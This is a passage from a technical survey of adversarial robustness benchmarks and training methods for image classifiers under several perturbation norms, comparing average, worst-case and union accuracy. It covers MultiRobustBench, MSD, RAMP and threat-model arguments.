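| C8 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 | 66.4 | 65.6 |

C19 has a higher mean area than C9 over three distances, but falls almost six points behind when the mean includes ℓ0. The order of C11 and C8 also reverses. None of these four models was trained against ℓ0, so including it tests whether their robustness carries over to a new distance. A tester interested only in the other three distances has no reason to include it. The order is steadier here if the models are ranked by their lowest area, since C11 has the highest minimum and C19 the lowest with or without ℓ0.

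C19's lead in the mean over three distances also depends on which models are in the pool. If a new model raised the area under the best ℓ∞ curve by more than 16%, C9 would have the higher mean.

Even under ℓ2 alone, the order of C19 and C9 depends on the summary. At the usual budget of 0.5, C19 ranks fifth of the 20 models with 70.3% accuracy, and C9 ranks fifteenth with 58.9%. By area under the curve, C9 ranks seventh with a score of 60.4, and C19 ranks eighth with 59.5. Their curves cross somewhere beyond 0.5, and C9's lead at larger budgets more than makes up for its deficit at smaller ones.

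#### Rejecting a defence after one test

Scionis and colleagues suggest first testing a new defence with an attack ensemble that takes little compute. If the resulting curve is already below an established defence's curve from the full ensemble, the tester can reject the new defence without running the full ensemble on it, since further search can only lower its curve.

In their example, they reject C9 in favour of C6, a model trained against ℓ∞, after a third of the full computation. The reasoning is valid for ℓ∞, where C9's curve is lower at every budget. But under ℓ1, C6 has 7.8% accuracy and C9 has 40.3%. Their averages are nearly the same, 45.7% for C6 and 45.1% for C9, and C9's worst-attack accuracy is 28 points higher. A tester who wants robustness to several distances would need to run the quick test under each of them before rejecting a model.

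### The competitiveness ratio in MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, had separate leaderboards for average and worst-case robustness. It ran 181 tests on each of 16 CIFAR-10 models: nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and one test on unaltered images.

Both scores compare the tested model's accuracy $R_a$ with the accuracy $R_a^*$ of a specialised model. To estimate $R_a^*$ for each attack at each strength, Dai and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks against that attack and averaged their accuracies. They call $100\times R_a/R_a^*$ the competitiveness ratio. The worst-case score is the lowest ratio in the $m=181$ tests, and the average score is the mean:

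$$\text{average score}=\frac{100}{m}\sum_a\frac{R_a}{R_a^*}.$$

A ratio can exceed 100 if the tested model uses a better architecture or more data than the specialised one. This is an invented example with four tests:

| Test | Tested model | Specialised model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 94% | 95.7 |
| ℓ∞, small budget | 45% | 60% | 75.0 |
| Elastic deformation, medium strength | 2% | 40% | 5.0 |
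| ℓ1, large budget | 6% | 12% | 50.0 |

The average score is 56.4 and the worst-case score is 5.0. The large ℓ1 budget is hard even for the specialised model, so the tested model's 6% accuracy still gives a ratio of 50. Elastic deformation gives the lowest ratio because a specialised model can resist much of it and the tested model resists almost none.

The next table gives the top three models on each leaderboard in 2023. Where a model ranks outside the top three, the table replaces its score with the limit implied by the third-placed score.

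| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues' method on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 (1st) | at most 2.47 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues' method on ℓ2, with extra data | 91.79% | 65.44 (2nd) | at most 2.47 |
| Madaan and colleagues' method without extra data | 81.45% | 63.54 (3rd) | at most 2.47 |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 72.47% | at most 63.54 (4th or 5th) | 3.30 (1st) |
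| PAT | 71.58% | at most 63.54 (6th) | 3.04 (2nd) |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.14% | at most 63.54 (4th or 5th) | 2.47 (3rd) |

Madaan and colleagues' method trains on a randomly chosen type of attack for each image. Variation regularisation, from an earlier paper by three of the benchmark's authors, penalises a model for giving different outputs to two altered versions of the same image.

The top three models on the worst-case leaderboard ranked fourth to sixth on the leaderboard for the average. This disagreement is milder than the one between C19 and C9.

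Those three models also had the lowest ordinary accuracy of all 16. Dai and colleagues suggest that improving worst-case robustness may lower ordinary accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, since two of the three models are versions of PAT with the same architecture.

These rankings describe the defences available in 2023. Dai and colleagues intended to add new models and stronger attacks, and either could change the rankings. In 2026, *Auto-ART* still cited the original results as its main evidence on worst-case robustness to several attacks.

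### Why the worst-case scores were so low

A specialised model can't be more than 100% accurate, so a worst-case score of 3.30 means the tested model had at most 3.3% accuracy in at least one test. Each of the other 15 models also had accuracy this low in at least one test.

A classifier that always gives the same answer would have come first on the worst-case leaderboard with a score of at least 10, about three times the best real score. Dai and colleagues correctly describe the best real score as worse than random guessing, although a classifier that always gives the same answer is also wrong on 90% of unaltered images.

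#### The strongest budgets

The benchmark's largest budgets far exceed the ones the models trained on. For ℓ2, the largest is 2.5, five times the training budget of 0.5. For ℓ1, it is 30, nearly four times the training budget of about 7.8, and for ℓ∞, it is 0.1, about three times the training budget of 8/255. The model with the best average score trained on budgets that cover only 16 of the 181 tests.

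Dividing by a specialised model's accuracy corrects for budgets that no model can withstand, but not for budgets that a model could withstand only by training at that strength. A model trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 may have almost no accuracy at 2.5, while one trained at 2.5 keeps some. The first model's ratio at 2.5 is then close to zero, even if it is an excellent defence within the threat model it was built for.

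The type of attack probably mattered more than its strength. In conference slides about the benchmark, Dai and colleagues say attacks that move pixels generally determine the worst-case scores. None of the 16 models had trained on such attacks. When Dai and colleagues retrained PAT models, elastic deformation also determined how extra data affected the worst-case score.

A tester can't distinguish between the two explanations from the minimum over all strengths alone, because that minimum could have come from any strength. The tester could recalculate the worst-case score with a lower limit on strength, or report the lowest ratio for each type of attack. The benchmark's website offered curves of accuracy against strength for each type.

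A model that Rebuffi and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ had the best ratio on elastic deformation, averaged over strengths. It ranked seventh on the overall average and was not among the top three on the worst-case score.

#### The minimum of a ratio

The worst-case score uses only one of the 181 ratios. In the invented example, raising accuracy under elastic deformation from 2% to 20% would increase the score from 5 to 50, but raising accuracy under the small ℓ∞ budget from 45% to 60% would leave it at 5.

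Differences between scores this low can also come from very few images. The top two models on the worst-case leaderboard were 0.26 apart. If both had their lowest ratio in the same test, that gap is at most 26 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, or about ten if the specialised model had 40% accuracy.

The order of operations also affects the scores. Dai and colleagues tried dividing the tested model's lowest accuracy by the lowest accuracy of any specialised model. In the example, this gives 2/12, or 16.7, instead of 5.0. The alternative can never be lower than the original, because it divides by the smallest specialised accuracy. On the real models, the same three led, but in reverse order. For the average, dividing the mean accuracies kept the top three in the same order. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which few models led on each score than of which of them best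 resisted the worst attack.

The benchmark's third score, the stability constant, has a related problem, because a tiny error in an attack's estimated difficulty could change it greatly. Difficulty is the error of a specialised model. To measure how sharply accuracy can change between attacks of similar difficulty, the tester pairs an attack inside the training budget with any other attack whose difficulty is within three percentage points, divides the difference in accuracy by the difference in difficulty, and reports the largest result from all such pairs. PAT's constant was 5,823, which is about what a 58-point difference in accuracy would give if the two difficulties differed by only 0.01 points. Dai and colleagues advise comparing the constant only between models with the same training attacks.

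### Longer training and extra data

Changes in training can raise the average score without raising the worst-case score. Dai and colleagues studied this by training ResNet-18 networks, usually three times each. They ran most of the training for 200 rounds and saved a copy of the network every five rounds to test the effect of training length. To test the effect of extra data, they drew 70% of each training batch from a set of a million synthetic images.

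| Trained against | Worst-case score with longer training | Worst-case score with extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes by a neural network's measure (PAT) | fell | about the same |
| ℓ∞ | fell in the first 50 rounds, then stayed about the same | about the same |
| ℓ2 | fell in the first 50 rounds, then stayed about the same | fell |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | fell quickly in the first 10 rounds, then slowly | rose |

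The average score generally rose in all eight cases, which fits the original leaderboard. There, Madaan and colleagues' method scored 67.76 with extra data and 63.54 without it, but neither version reached the top three on the worst-case score.

The worst-case score falls early in training partly because the network starts untrained and performs at chance level. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training, the whole decline happens as the network begins to learn. Stopping early would keep the score higher, but the model would be close to useless. The later declines are stronger evidence of a conflict, because they continue after the model has learned to classify images.

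For PAT, the decline came from elastic deformation. For most other types of attack, the lowest ratio peaked at the end of training. Against PAT's own training attack, the peak came after about 100 rounds and the ratio then fell, which Dai and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They also added elastic deformation to the training, using whichever of the two attacks gave the higher loss. The curves hardly changed, so including the worst attack in training did not fix the weakness in this case. They tried only one strength of elastic deformation, 0.7 on a scale up to 1, and other strengths or ways of combining the attacks might work better.

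The results of these experiments are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's, because Dai and colleagues used weaker ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks to save time. The leaderboard's stronger attacks might have removed the 1.4-point lead that PAT with extra data had over the leaderboard's best average score. Comparisons within the experiments are safer because all the models faced the same attacks, although a weak attack can still hide a loss of robustness.

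Network size, unlike extra data, mostly affected the two scores in the same direction. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher on both than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Among the networks trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together, ResNet-34 had the best average score and ResNet-18 the best worst-case score. Among the PAT models, however, the larger networks tended to have higher minimum ratios under colour changes and one of the two pixel-shifting attacks, so the best size also depends on which attacks the tester includes.

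## Training for the average and training for the worst case

A developer who knows which summary will be used to rank defences can try to train for it. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training methods, one aimed at average accuracy and one at union accuracy. In later tests, training for union accuracy usually raised it by a few points with little loss of average accuracy. But in one well-known comparison, training for union accuracy gave lower union accuracy than training for the average.

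### The two objectives

Both methods extend adversarial training, and both run every attack on every training image. Let $L_a$ be the model's loss on the version of an image that attack a produces, with m attacks in all. Average training trains on all m versions, and worst-case training only on the version with the highest loss:

$$\text{average: }\ \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_a L_a\Big],\qquad \text{worst-case: }\ \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a L_a\Big].$$

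If an image has losses of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2 under three attacks, worst-case training uses only the first attacked version until its loss falls below 0.5.

These formulas have the same form as average and union accuracy, but they use the loss instead of counting errors. Suppose one image has a worst loss of 5.0 and another has 0.8. Reducing the first to 4.0 lowers the training objective by 1.0, but the model still gets that image wrong. Reducing the second to 0.6 lowers the objective by 0.2, but it raises the probability of the correct class from 45% to 55%, which guarantees a correct answer.

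### A task on which neither objective can succeed

No training method can bring the average error over ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks below one half in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature $x_0$ equals y with probability $p_0$ and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for a constant α. The ℓ∞ budget is 2η and the ℓ1 budget is 2.

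With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02 and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.04. A classifier that adds up the weak features has 97.7% accuracy without an attack, because their sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100. An ℓ1 adversary can move the sum by only 2. An ℓ∞ adversary can move it by 400, which reduces accuracy to 2.3%, so the classifier's average accuracy over the two attacks is just under 50%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, with $p_0$ = 0.95, has 95% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 0% under ℓ1.

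The general result follows from comparing two attacked inputs:

1. An ℓ∞ adversary takes an input of class +1 and subtracts 2η from every weak feature. The weak features now have the distribution of class −1, and the strong feature still has that of class +1.
2. An ℓ1 adversary takes an input of class −1 and reverses the sign of the strong feature, which uses exactly its budget of 2. The strong feature now has the distribution of class +1, and the weak features still have that of class −1.

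The two kinds of input have the same distribution but different correct answers. No answer is right for both, so the two error rates add up to at least 1. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the mean of the four error rates is at least one half. Average accuracy is therefore at most one half, and so is union accuracy, which can't exceed it.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the adversary move the strong feature to any of N positions. A classifier that ignores those positions depends on weak features that ℓ∞ noise can reverse. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

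### How far the objectives succeed on images

Tramèr and Boneh measured the conflict on real images by comparing their models with specialised ones, each trained against one attack. Without a conflict, a single model could match every specialised model. Its average accuracy would then be the mean of theirs, and its union accuracy could be as high as the lowest of theirs. The table gives average accuracy followed by union accuracy.

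| Test | Average training | Worst-case training | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 62.5%, 59.4% | 64.1%, 61.1% | 68.6%, 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 73.0%, 65.2% | 72.4%, 65.7% | 76.8%, 71.0% |
| Digits, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 63.0%, 49.9% | 63.4%, 52.4% | 80.5%, 71.8% |
| Digits, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 87.3%, 82.9% | 87.6%, 83.8% | 93.0%, 91.4% |

The CIFAR-10 budgets are 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1, both well below the usual budgets. The budgets on digits are 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2.

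Worst-case training has the higher union accuracy in all four tests and the higher average accuracy in three. Average training has the higher average in the fourth, by 0.6 points. With 1,000 test images, any of these gaps could be due to chance. The shortfall from the last column is larger, at four to six points on CIFAR-10 and up to 19 points on digits.

Part of the shortfall comes from the training rather than an unavoidable conflict. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a model could check for these pixels, use the classifier trained on rotations if it finds them, and otherwise use the one trained on ℓ∞. This would give the best possible average, 76.8%, yet average training reached only 73.0%. Both of their methods also reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training data, so the remaining errors come from a failure to generalise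 to new images.

#### Training attacks that miss

On digits, the attacks used in training also failed to find many harmful changes. Most pixels in these images are exactly 0. A model trained against ℓ∞ attacks learns filters that ignore any pixel below a threshold of about 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so gradient-based attacks miss these changes.

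As a result, the ℓ∞-trained model had a lower training loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the models trained on those attacks. But its accuracy was only about 12% when Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that don't use gradients. The models trained on all three distances learned the same filters, and their training loss was low partly because the training attacks were failing.

### Multi steepest descent

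Worst-case training runs a separate attack for each distance and compares only the final results. Maini and colleagues argue that each attack therefore misses changes that it could find by using the other distances along the way. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), makes the comparison at every step:

1. Start with no change, δ = 0, and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Take one trial step for each distance. The ℓ∞ step moves every number by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. The ℓ2 step follows the gradient. The ℓ1 step changes only a few numbers, chosen from those where the gradient is largest.
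3. If a trial step leaves the set of changes allowed for its distance, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Compute the loss at all three results and keep the change with the highest loss as the new δ.
5. Repeat, 50 times for CIFAR-10, and train the model on the final image.

The step that raises the loss most depends on the gradient. With Maini and colleagues' step sizes, if all 3,072 numbers in an image affect the loss equally, the ℓ∞ step raises it about eight times as much as the ℓ1 or ℓ2 step. If only a few numbers affect the loss, the ℓ1 step raises it more. An attack can therefore begin with ℓ∞ steps and finish with ℓ1 steps. The final perturbation always lies within the budget for at least one distance, so MSD does not train on the blended attacks that Tramèr and Boneh also tested.

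The next table compares the three methods. The CIFAR-10 budgets are 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, and the budgets for the digits are those used in Tramèr and Boneh's tests. The averages are plain means of the three accuracies.

| Dataset | Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-case | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 34.9% |
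| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 55.1% | 47.0% |
| Digits | Average | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| Digits | Worst-case | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| Digits | MSD | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 58.4% |

MSD has the highest average and union accuracy on both datasets. Maini and colleagues' abstract on the ICML website gives MSD's CIFAR-10 union accuracy as 46.1% instead of 47.0%, but both versions give 40.6% for average training.

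### Why worst-case training lost on its own metric

Worst-case training gives higher union accuracy than average training on digits, as its objective would suggest, but 5.7 points lower on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues conclude that both methods can settle on a poor balance between the distances, and that which one does worse depends on the dataset.

The worst-case model is 2.4 points more accurate than the average-trained one under ℓ∞ attacks but 14.6 points less accurate under ℓ1 attacks. A likely explanation is that the ℓ∞ version of an image often had the highest loss, so worst-case training rarely used the ℓ1 version, whereas average training always does. Hidden gradients don't explain the ℓ1 gap, because a gradient-based ℓ1 attack alone reduced the worst-case model's accuracy to 39.5%, and adding the other ℓ1 attacks reduced it only to 39.4%. Maini and colleagues saw a similar drift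 on digits, where they stopped worst-case training after four of the 15 planned rounds because more training favoured robustness to ℓ∞.

They also had to change the objectives to get these results. For both average and worst-case training on CIFAR-10, they used an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 instead of the test budget of 0.5, because this gave better models.

Results also depended heavily on settings such as the attacks' step sizes. In a quick test on digits with four attacks, only 10% of the settings tried for worst-case training gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%. Nearly all the models exceeded 50% when the test included only gradient-based attacks, so a developer who checked them with the training attacks would have had little sign that many did worse against all four.

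### Letting an adversary set the weights in training

Average and worst-case training are the two ends of a range. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2021), cover the whole range by giving each attack a weight $w_a$, with no negative weights and a total of 1. The adversary chooses the weights as well as the changes to the image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{w,\,\delta}\ \sum_a w_aL_a-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_a\Big(w_a-\frac{1}{m}\Big)^2\Big].$$

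The second term is a penalty for moving away from equal weights. With γ = 0, the adversary puts all the weight on the attack with the highest loss, as in worst-case training, while a very large γ keeps the weights equal, as in average training. Suppose the losses under three attacks are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. With γ = 3, the best weights for the adversary are 43%, 30% and 27%, and with γ = 0.5 they are 90%, 10% and 0%. The method approximates the best weights by alternating between updating the model and taking several small steps on the weights and the attacks.

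Wang and colleagues also retested Maini and colleagues' models with AutoAttack. The last column of this CIFAR-10 table gives the arithmetic mean of the separate AutoAttack accuracies.

| Training | Union, Maini and colleagues' attacks | Union, AutoAttack | Average, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 34.9% | 30.8% | 45.7% |
| Average | 40.6% | 40.4% | 55.0% |
| MSD | 47.0% | 44.1% | 53.9% |
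| Adversarial weights | 48.7% | 46.2% | 54.5% |

AutoAttack lowered every union accuracy but didn't change the ranking. MSD's lead over average training shrank from 6.4 points to 3.7, and worst-case training fell further behind. Weak test attacks therefore don't explain the poor result of worst-case training.

Average training now has the highest average, but this depends on a doubtful ℓ1 result. Its ℓ1 accuracy is 58.8% under AutoAttack but 54.0% under the earlier attacks, so AutoAttack either missed some harmful changes or was run on different images. With the lower of the two measurements for each distance, average training has a lower average than both MSD and adversarial weights, though all three averages are within 0.6 points.

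The table also can't show how much the adjustable weights themselves helped, because Wang and colleagues took the average-trained and worst-case models from Maini and colleagues instead of training their own with γ at its two extremes.

The digits results show how much a union accuracy from this period depends on the test, since the same model's score varied by more than ten points. Maini and colleagues measured 65.2% for their MSD model when they imitated Tramèr and Boneh's tests, and 58.4% with more attacks and ten restarts of each. Wang and colleagues measured 55.9% for that model with AutoAttack and 54.8% with an extended version of AutoAttack.

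### RAMP and the price of union accuracy

Jiang and Singh, in *RAMP* (2024), start from a model trained against ℓ∞ and observe that a single round of training on ℓ1 attacks removes much of its ℓ∞ robustness. RAMP trains on the more damaging of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions of each image and adds a second loss to protect what the model has already learned:

$$L=L_{\max}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The second term applies only to images that the model classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. It measures how much the predicted probabilities under the ℓ1 attack differ from those under the ℓ∞ attack, and λ sets the term's weight. RAMP leaves out the ℓ2 attack because, at the usual budgets, it is the easiest of the three to resist.

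RAMP also trains on unaltered images, to limit the loss of accuracy on them. In every round, it calculates an ordinary update to the model from unaltered images and an adversarial update from attacked images. It compares the two layer by layer, discards the ordinary update in any layer where it points against the adversarial one, and combines the rest with the adversarial update.

The table gives Jiang and Singh's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The budgets are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, all tests use AutoAttack, and the accuracies are means over five training runs. The figures for the older methods come from a later paper by Croce and Hein. SAT, from Madaan and colleagues, chooses an attack at random for each image, and E-AT chooses only between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

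| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ∞ | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 54.6% | 42.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 53.4% | 43.9% |
| Worst-case | 80.4% | 45.7% | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1% | 45.5% | 53.5% | 44.0% |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2% | 46.0% | 53.4% | 44.6% |

Here worst-case training gives union accuracy 3.9 points higher than average training does, the opposite of Maini and colleagues' result for the same kind of network. This is the better evidence because it comes from five runs per method, and the earlier result was probably due to how those particular models were trained.

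The averages are all within about 1.2 points of each other, while union accuracy ranges over 4.5 points. Compared with average training, worst-case training raises ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points and lowers ℓ1 and ℓ2 accuracy by 3.5 and 2.4 points. These changes nearly cancel in the average, but union accuracy rises because every method in the table is least accurate against ℓ∞ attacks. Ordinary accuracy falls by 4.2 points, more than either ℓ1 or ℓ2 accuracy.

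RAMP's advantage over worst-case training is small. At λ = 2 the two methods have equal union accuracy, though RAMP has 1.7 points more ordinary accuracy. At λ = 5 RAMP leads by 0.6 points, which is no more than the variation between runs.

RAMP's lead over E-AT in union accuracy is larger when both start from a large network that already resists ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, RAMP's best union accuracy is 53.3%, with an average of 62.4%, using a network that had extra training data. With the same network, E-AT reaches 51.6% and 63.0%, so RAMP has the higher union accuracy but the lower average. On ImageNet, with budgets of 255 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞, RAMP's best union accuracy is 29.1%, with an average of 38.6%, compared with 23.4% and 37.9% for E-AT.

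Changing an attack's budget can remove the conflict between average and union accuracy. When Jiang and Singh raised the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to 1.5, the three methods they compared became least robust to ℓ2 attacks. E-AT, which never trains on ℓ2 attacks, has the highest average in the table above, but at the larger budget it had the lowest average (39.8%) and the lowest union accuracy (25.5%). Worst-case training had an average of 43.0% and a union accuracy of 35.6%, and RAMP had 43.9% and 37.1%.

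Models trained for the union also did better against six attacks they had not been trained on, including fog, snow and elastic deformation. RAMP had 26.1% union accuracy and 50.9% average accuracy, compared with 21.9% and 49.4% for E-AT. A model built to withstand natural image corruptions averaged 42.7% on the same attacks but had 0% union accuracy, because one attack succeeded on every image.

### Newer methods

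*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that the earlier experiments left open, the gap between training and test images. It proves that a model's error under attack on new data is at most its error on the training data plus a term that depends partly on how strongly the model's weights are correlated. The method adds a penalty on these correlations to adversarial training.

The proof covers ℓ2 changes within one budget, so it gives no guarantee for a union of distances. Jin and colleagues also test robustness to several distances, but the penalty doesn't balance one distance against another. A developer could add the penalty to either average or worst-case training.

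*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) trains one model against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, then uses MSD to train a curve of intermediate models between them. This way, no single set of weights has to resist attacks under every distance. Models near each end of the curve are more robust to attacks under that end's distance, while ℓ2 robustness is highest in between.

Zhang and Wang then choose four models from the curve, namely the best on unaltered images and the best under each of the three distances. They copy three layers from each model into a single network, which selects one version of each layer for every input. An adversary could try to steer an ℓ∞ attack towards layers that resist only ℓ1. To reduce this risk, Zhang and Wang consider only models whose worst-attack accuracy is within two points of the best on the curve. They judge the combined network by its union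 accuracy.

The tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, use the same budgets as the RAMP table. Robust CurveMoE's union accuracy there is 2.37 points higher than that of the better of two competing methods, one of which is MSD. Its ℓ1 accuracy is 28.4%, compared with 24.9% for MSD, and its ordinary accuracy is 58.3%, compared with 54.7%. On ImageNet-100, with budgets of 75 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞, the gain in union accuracy is 2.13 points.

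These union accuracies aren't comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. They also don't show whether Robust CurveMoE is better than RAMP, which was not one of the two competing methods.

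## Which summary fits an adversary who chooses the attack

Training for union accuracy usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so a developer needs a reason to prefer union accuracy to an average. Tramèr and Boneh think the average shows the trade-off between robustness to different threats most clearly, but for security they find it more natural to measure the error against an adversary who picks the worst change for each input. Whether they are right depends on what the adversary can do.

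### The argument for union accuracy

The argument needs four premises:

1. The adversary knows which attack works on each input, or can find out by trying.
2. It can use a different attack on each input.
3. It can run every attack in the set, at the stated budget and at a cost it will accept.
4. One success on an input is enough, and failed attempts cost nothing.

Take any row of the results table. If the row contains a 0, the adversary can find the attack that produced it, afford it and use it on that input, so it succeeds. If every entry is 1, no attack in the set works and it fails. Its success rate is therefore

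$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(1-\min_a z_{i,a}\big)=1-\text{union accuracy}.$$

Union accuracy counts inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack as successes for the adversary. It also assumes that the adversary cannot choose which inputs to attack. A spammer who can write several messages and send whichever gets through does better. Defence P from the earlier example has 70% union accuracy, but an adversary with five randomly drawn inputs to choose from can break at least one of them 83% of the time.

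The first premise is the one people doubt most often. Carlini and colleagues defend it with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a small, replaceable key is public. An adversary who has a copy of the model can run every attack in private and submit only an input that works, so the defender sees no failed attempts.

### Dropping the premises one at a time

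Defence Q fails on three of ten inputs under each of three attacks, and on different inputs each time. The table shows how often several adversaries succeed against it.

| Adversary | Matching summary | Success against Q |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four premises | Union accuracy | 90% |
| Can't tell which attack will work | Average weighted by its habits | 30% |
| Has to use one attack on every input | Worst-attack accuracy | 30% |
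| Has limited time or money | Curve of union accuracy against cost | 30% to 90% |
| Needs two different attacks to succeed on an input | Share of inputs with at least two failures | 0% |

#### The adversary can't tell which attack will work

If the adversary uses attack $a$ with frequency $q_a$ regardless of the input, the success rate is $\sum_a q_a(1-R_a)$, which is 1 minus the weighted average accuracy. For Q this is 30% whatever the frequencies. If the choice of attack depends on the input, the column accuracies no longer determine the success rate. An adversary who happened to choose a successful attack whenever one existed would succeed on 90% of inputs, and one who always happened to choose a failing attack would succeed on none.

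The adversary may also be able to see whether an attack failed and try another. Against Q, its success rate is then 30% after one attempt, 60% after two and 90% after three. The right summary is the average if the defender locks an account after one failed attempt, and union accuracy if the defender allows three attempts.

#### One attack has to serve for every input

An adversary might build a single tool, such as a filter that alters every image a user uploads, and be unable to adjust it afterwards. The best choice is then the attack that leaves the model with the lowest accuracy, so worst-attack accuracy determines the adversary's success rate. The same applies to an adversary who knows the model's overall accuracy under each attack but can't test individual inputs.

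In Tramèr and Boneh's results, knowing the best single attack usually raised the adversary's success rate more than the further step of choosing an attack for each input did. The table gives success rates calculated from their published accuracies. The uninformed adversary uses each attack equally often.

| Model | Uninformed | One attack for all inputs | Best attack for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
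| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞, tested on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 56.3% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-case training, same tests | 35.9% | 37.5% | 38.9% |
| Digits, average training, tested on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 37.0% | 46.1% | 50.1% |

The first model is weak against ℓ1, so an adversary who knows this gains 27 points. Choosing the attack separately for each input gains nothing more, because every image that fools the model under ℓ∞ also fools it under ℓ1. Tramèr and Boneh observe that their models trained on several attacks tend to withstand either all of the attacks on a given input or none. For such models, the three adversaries differ little.

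#### Attacks have a cost

Suppose the three attacks on Q take 1, 2 and 5 hours per input. An adversary that knows which attack works on each input succeeds on 30% of inputs with a limit of one hour per input, 60% with two hours and 90% with five. If it has to try the attacks in order, it needs limits of 1, 3 and 8 hours to reach the same rates. Plotting the share of surviving inputs against the time limit gives a curve like the robustness curve, with time in place of ε.

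If the limit is the size of the change, the result is an ordinary robustness curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* plots such curves for two classifiers on a task like Tramèr and Boneh's artificial one. With the numbers used earlier for that task, the classifier that adds up the weak features is more accurate up to an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.0036, beyond which the classifier that uses only the strong feature is.

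#### One success is not enough

Some adversaries profit from every success. If a defender blocks each altered image once it has caused harm, the adversary needs a new one each time, and it gains more from an input on which several attacks work. An adversary who runs all m attacks on every input has on average

$$m\,(1-\text{average accuracy})$$

successes per input. P, Q and R all have 70% average accuracy, so all three give this adversary 0.9 successes per input. This gives the average a meaning for security that does not depend on the adversary's habits, though it applies only if every success is worth the same.

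Other adversaries need several different attacks to succeed on the same input, perhaps because the defender checks each decision more than once.

| Attacks that must succeed on an input | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| At least two | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| All three | 30% | 0% | 10% |

Each column adds up to 90%, which is three times the average failure rate. Q is the worst defence against an adversary who needs one success and the best against an adversary who needs two.

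#### Most inputs come from ordinary users

All these success rates are measured on attacked inputs. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs may be unacceptable.

In Jiang and Singh's CIFAR-10 results, worst-case training gave 3.9 points higher union accuracy than average training but 4.2 points lower ordinary accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful, average training is the better choice unless the adversary attacks more than 52% of inputs. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 10%. Even a developer who accepts all four premises therefore has to weigh union accuracy against ordinary accuracy.

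### The game of Dai and colleagues

Dai and colleagues describe robustness to several attacks as a game, which runs as follows:

1. The environment fixes the set K of attacks that can occur during testing, the attacks that the defender may use in training, and a threshold γ.
2. The defender trains a model.
3. The defender wins if the model's error is at most γ times the lowest error that any available model could achieve.

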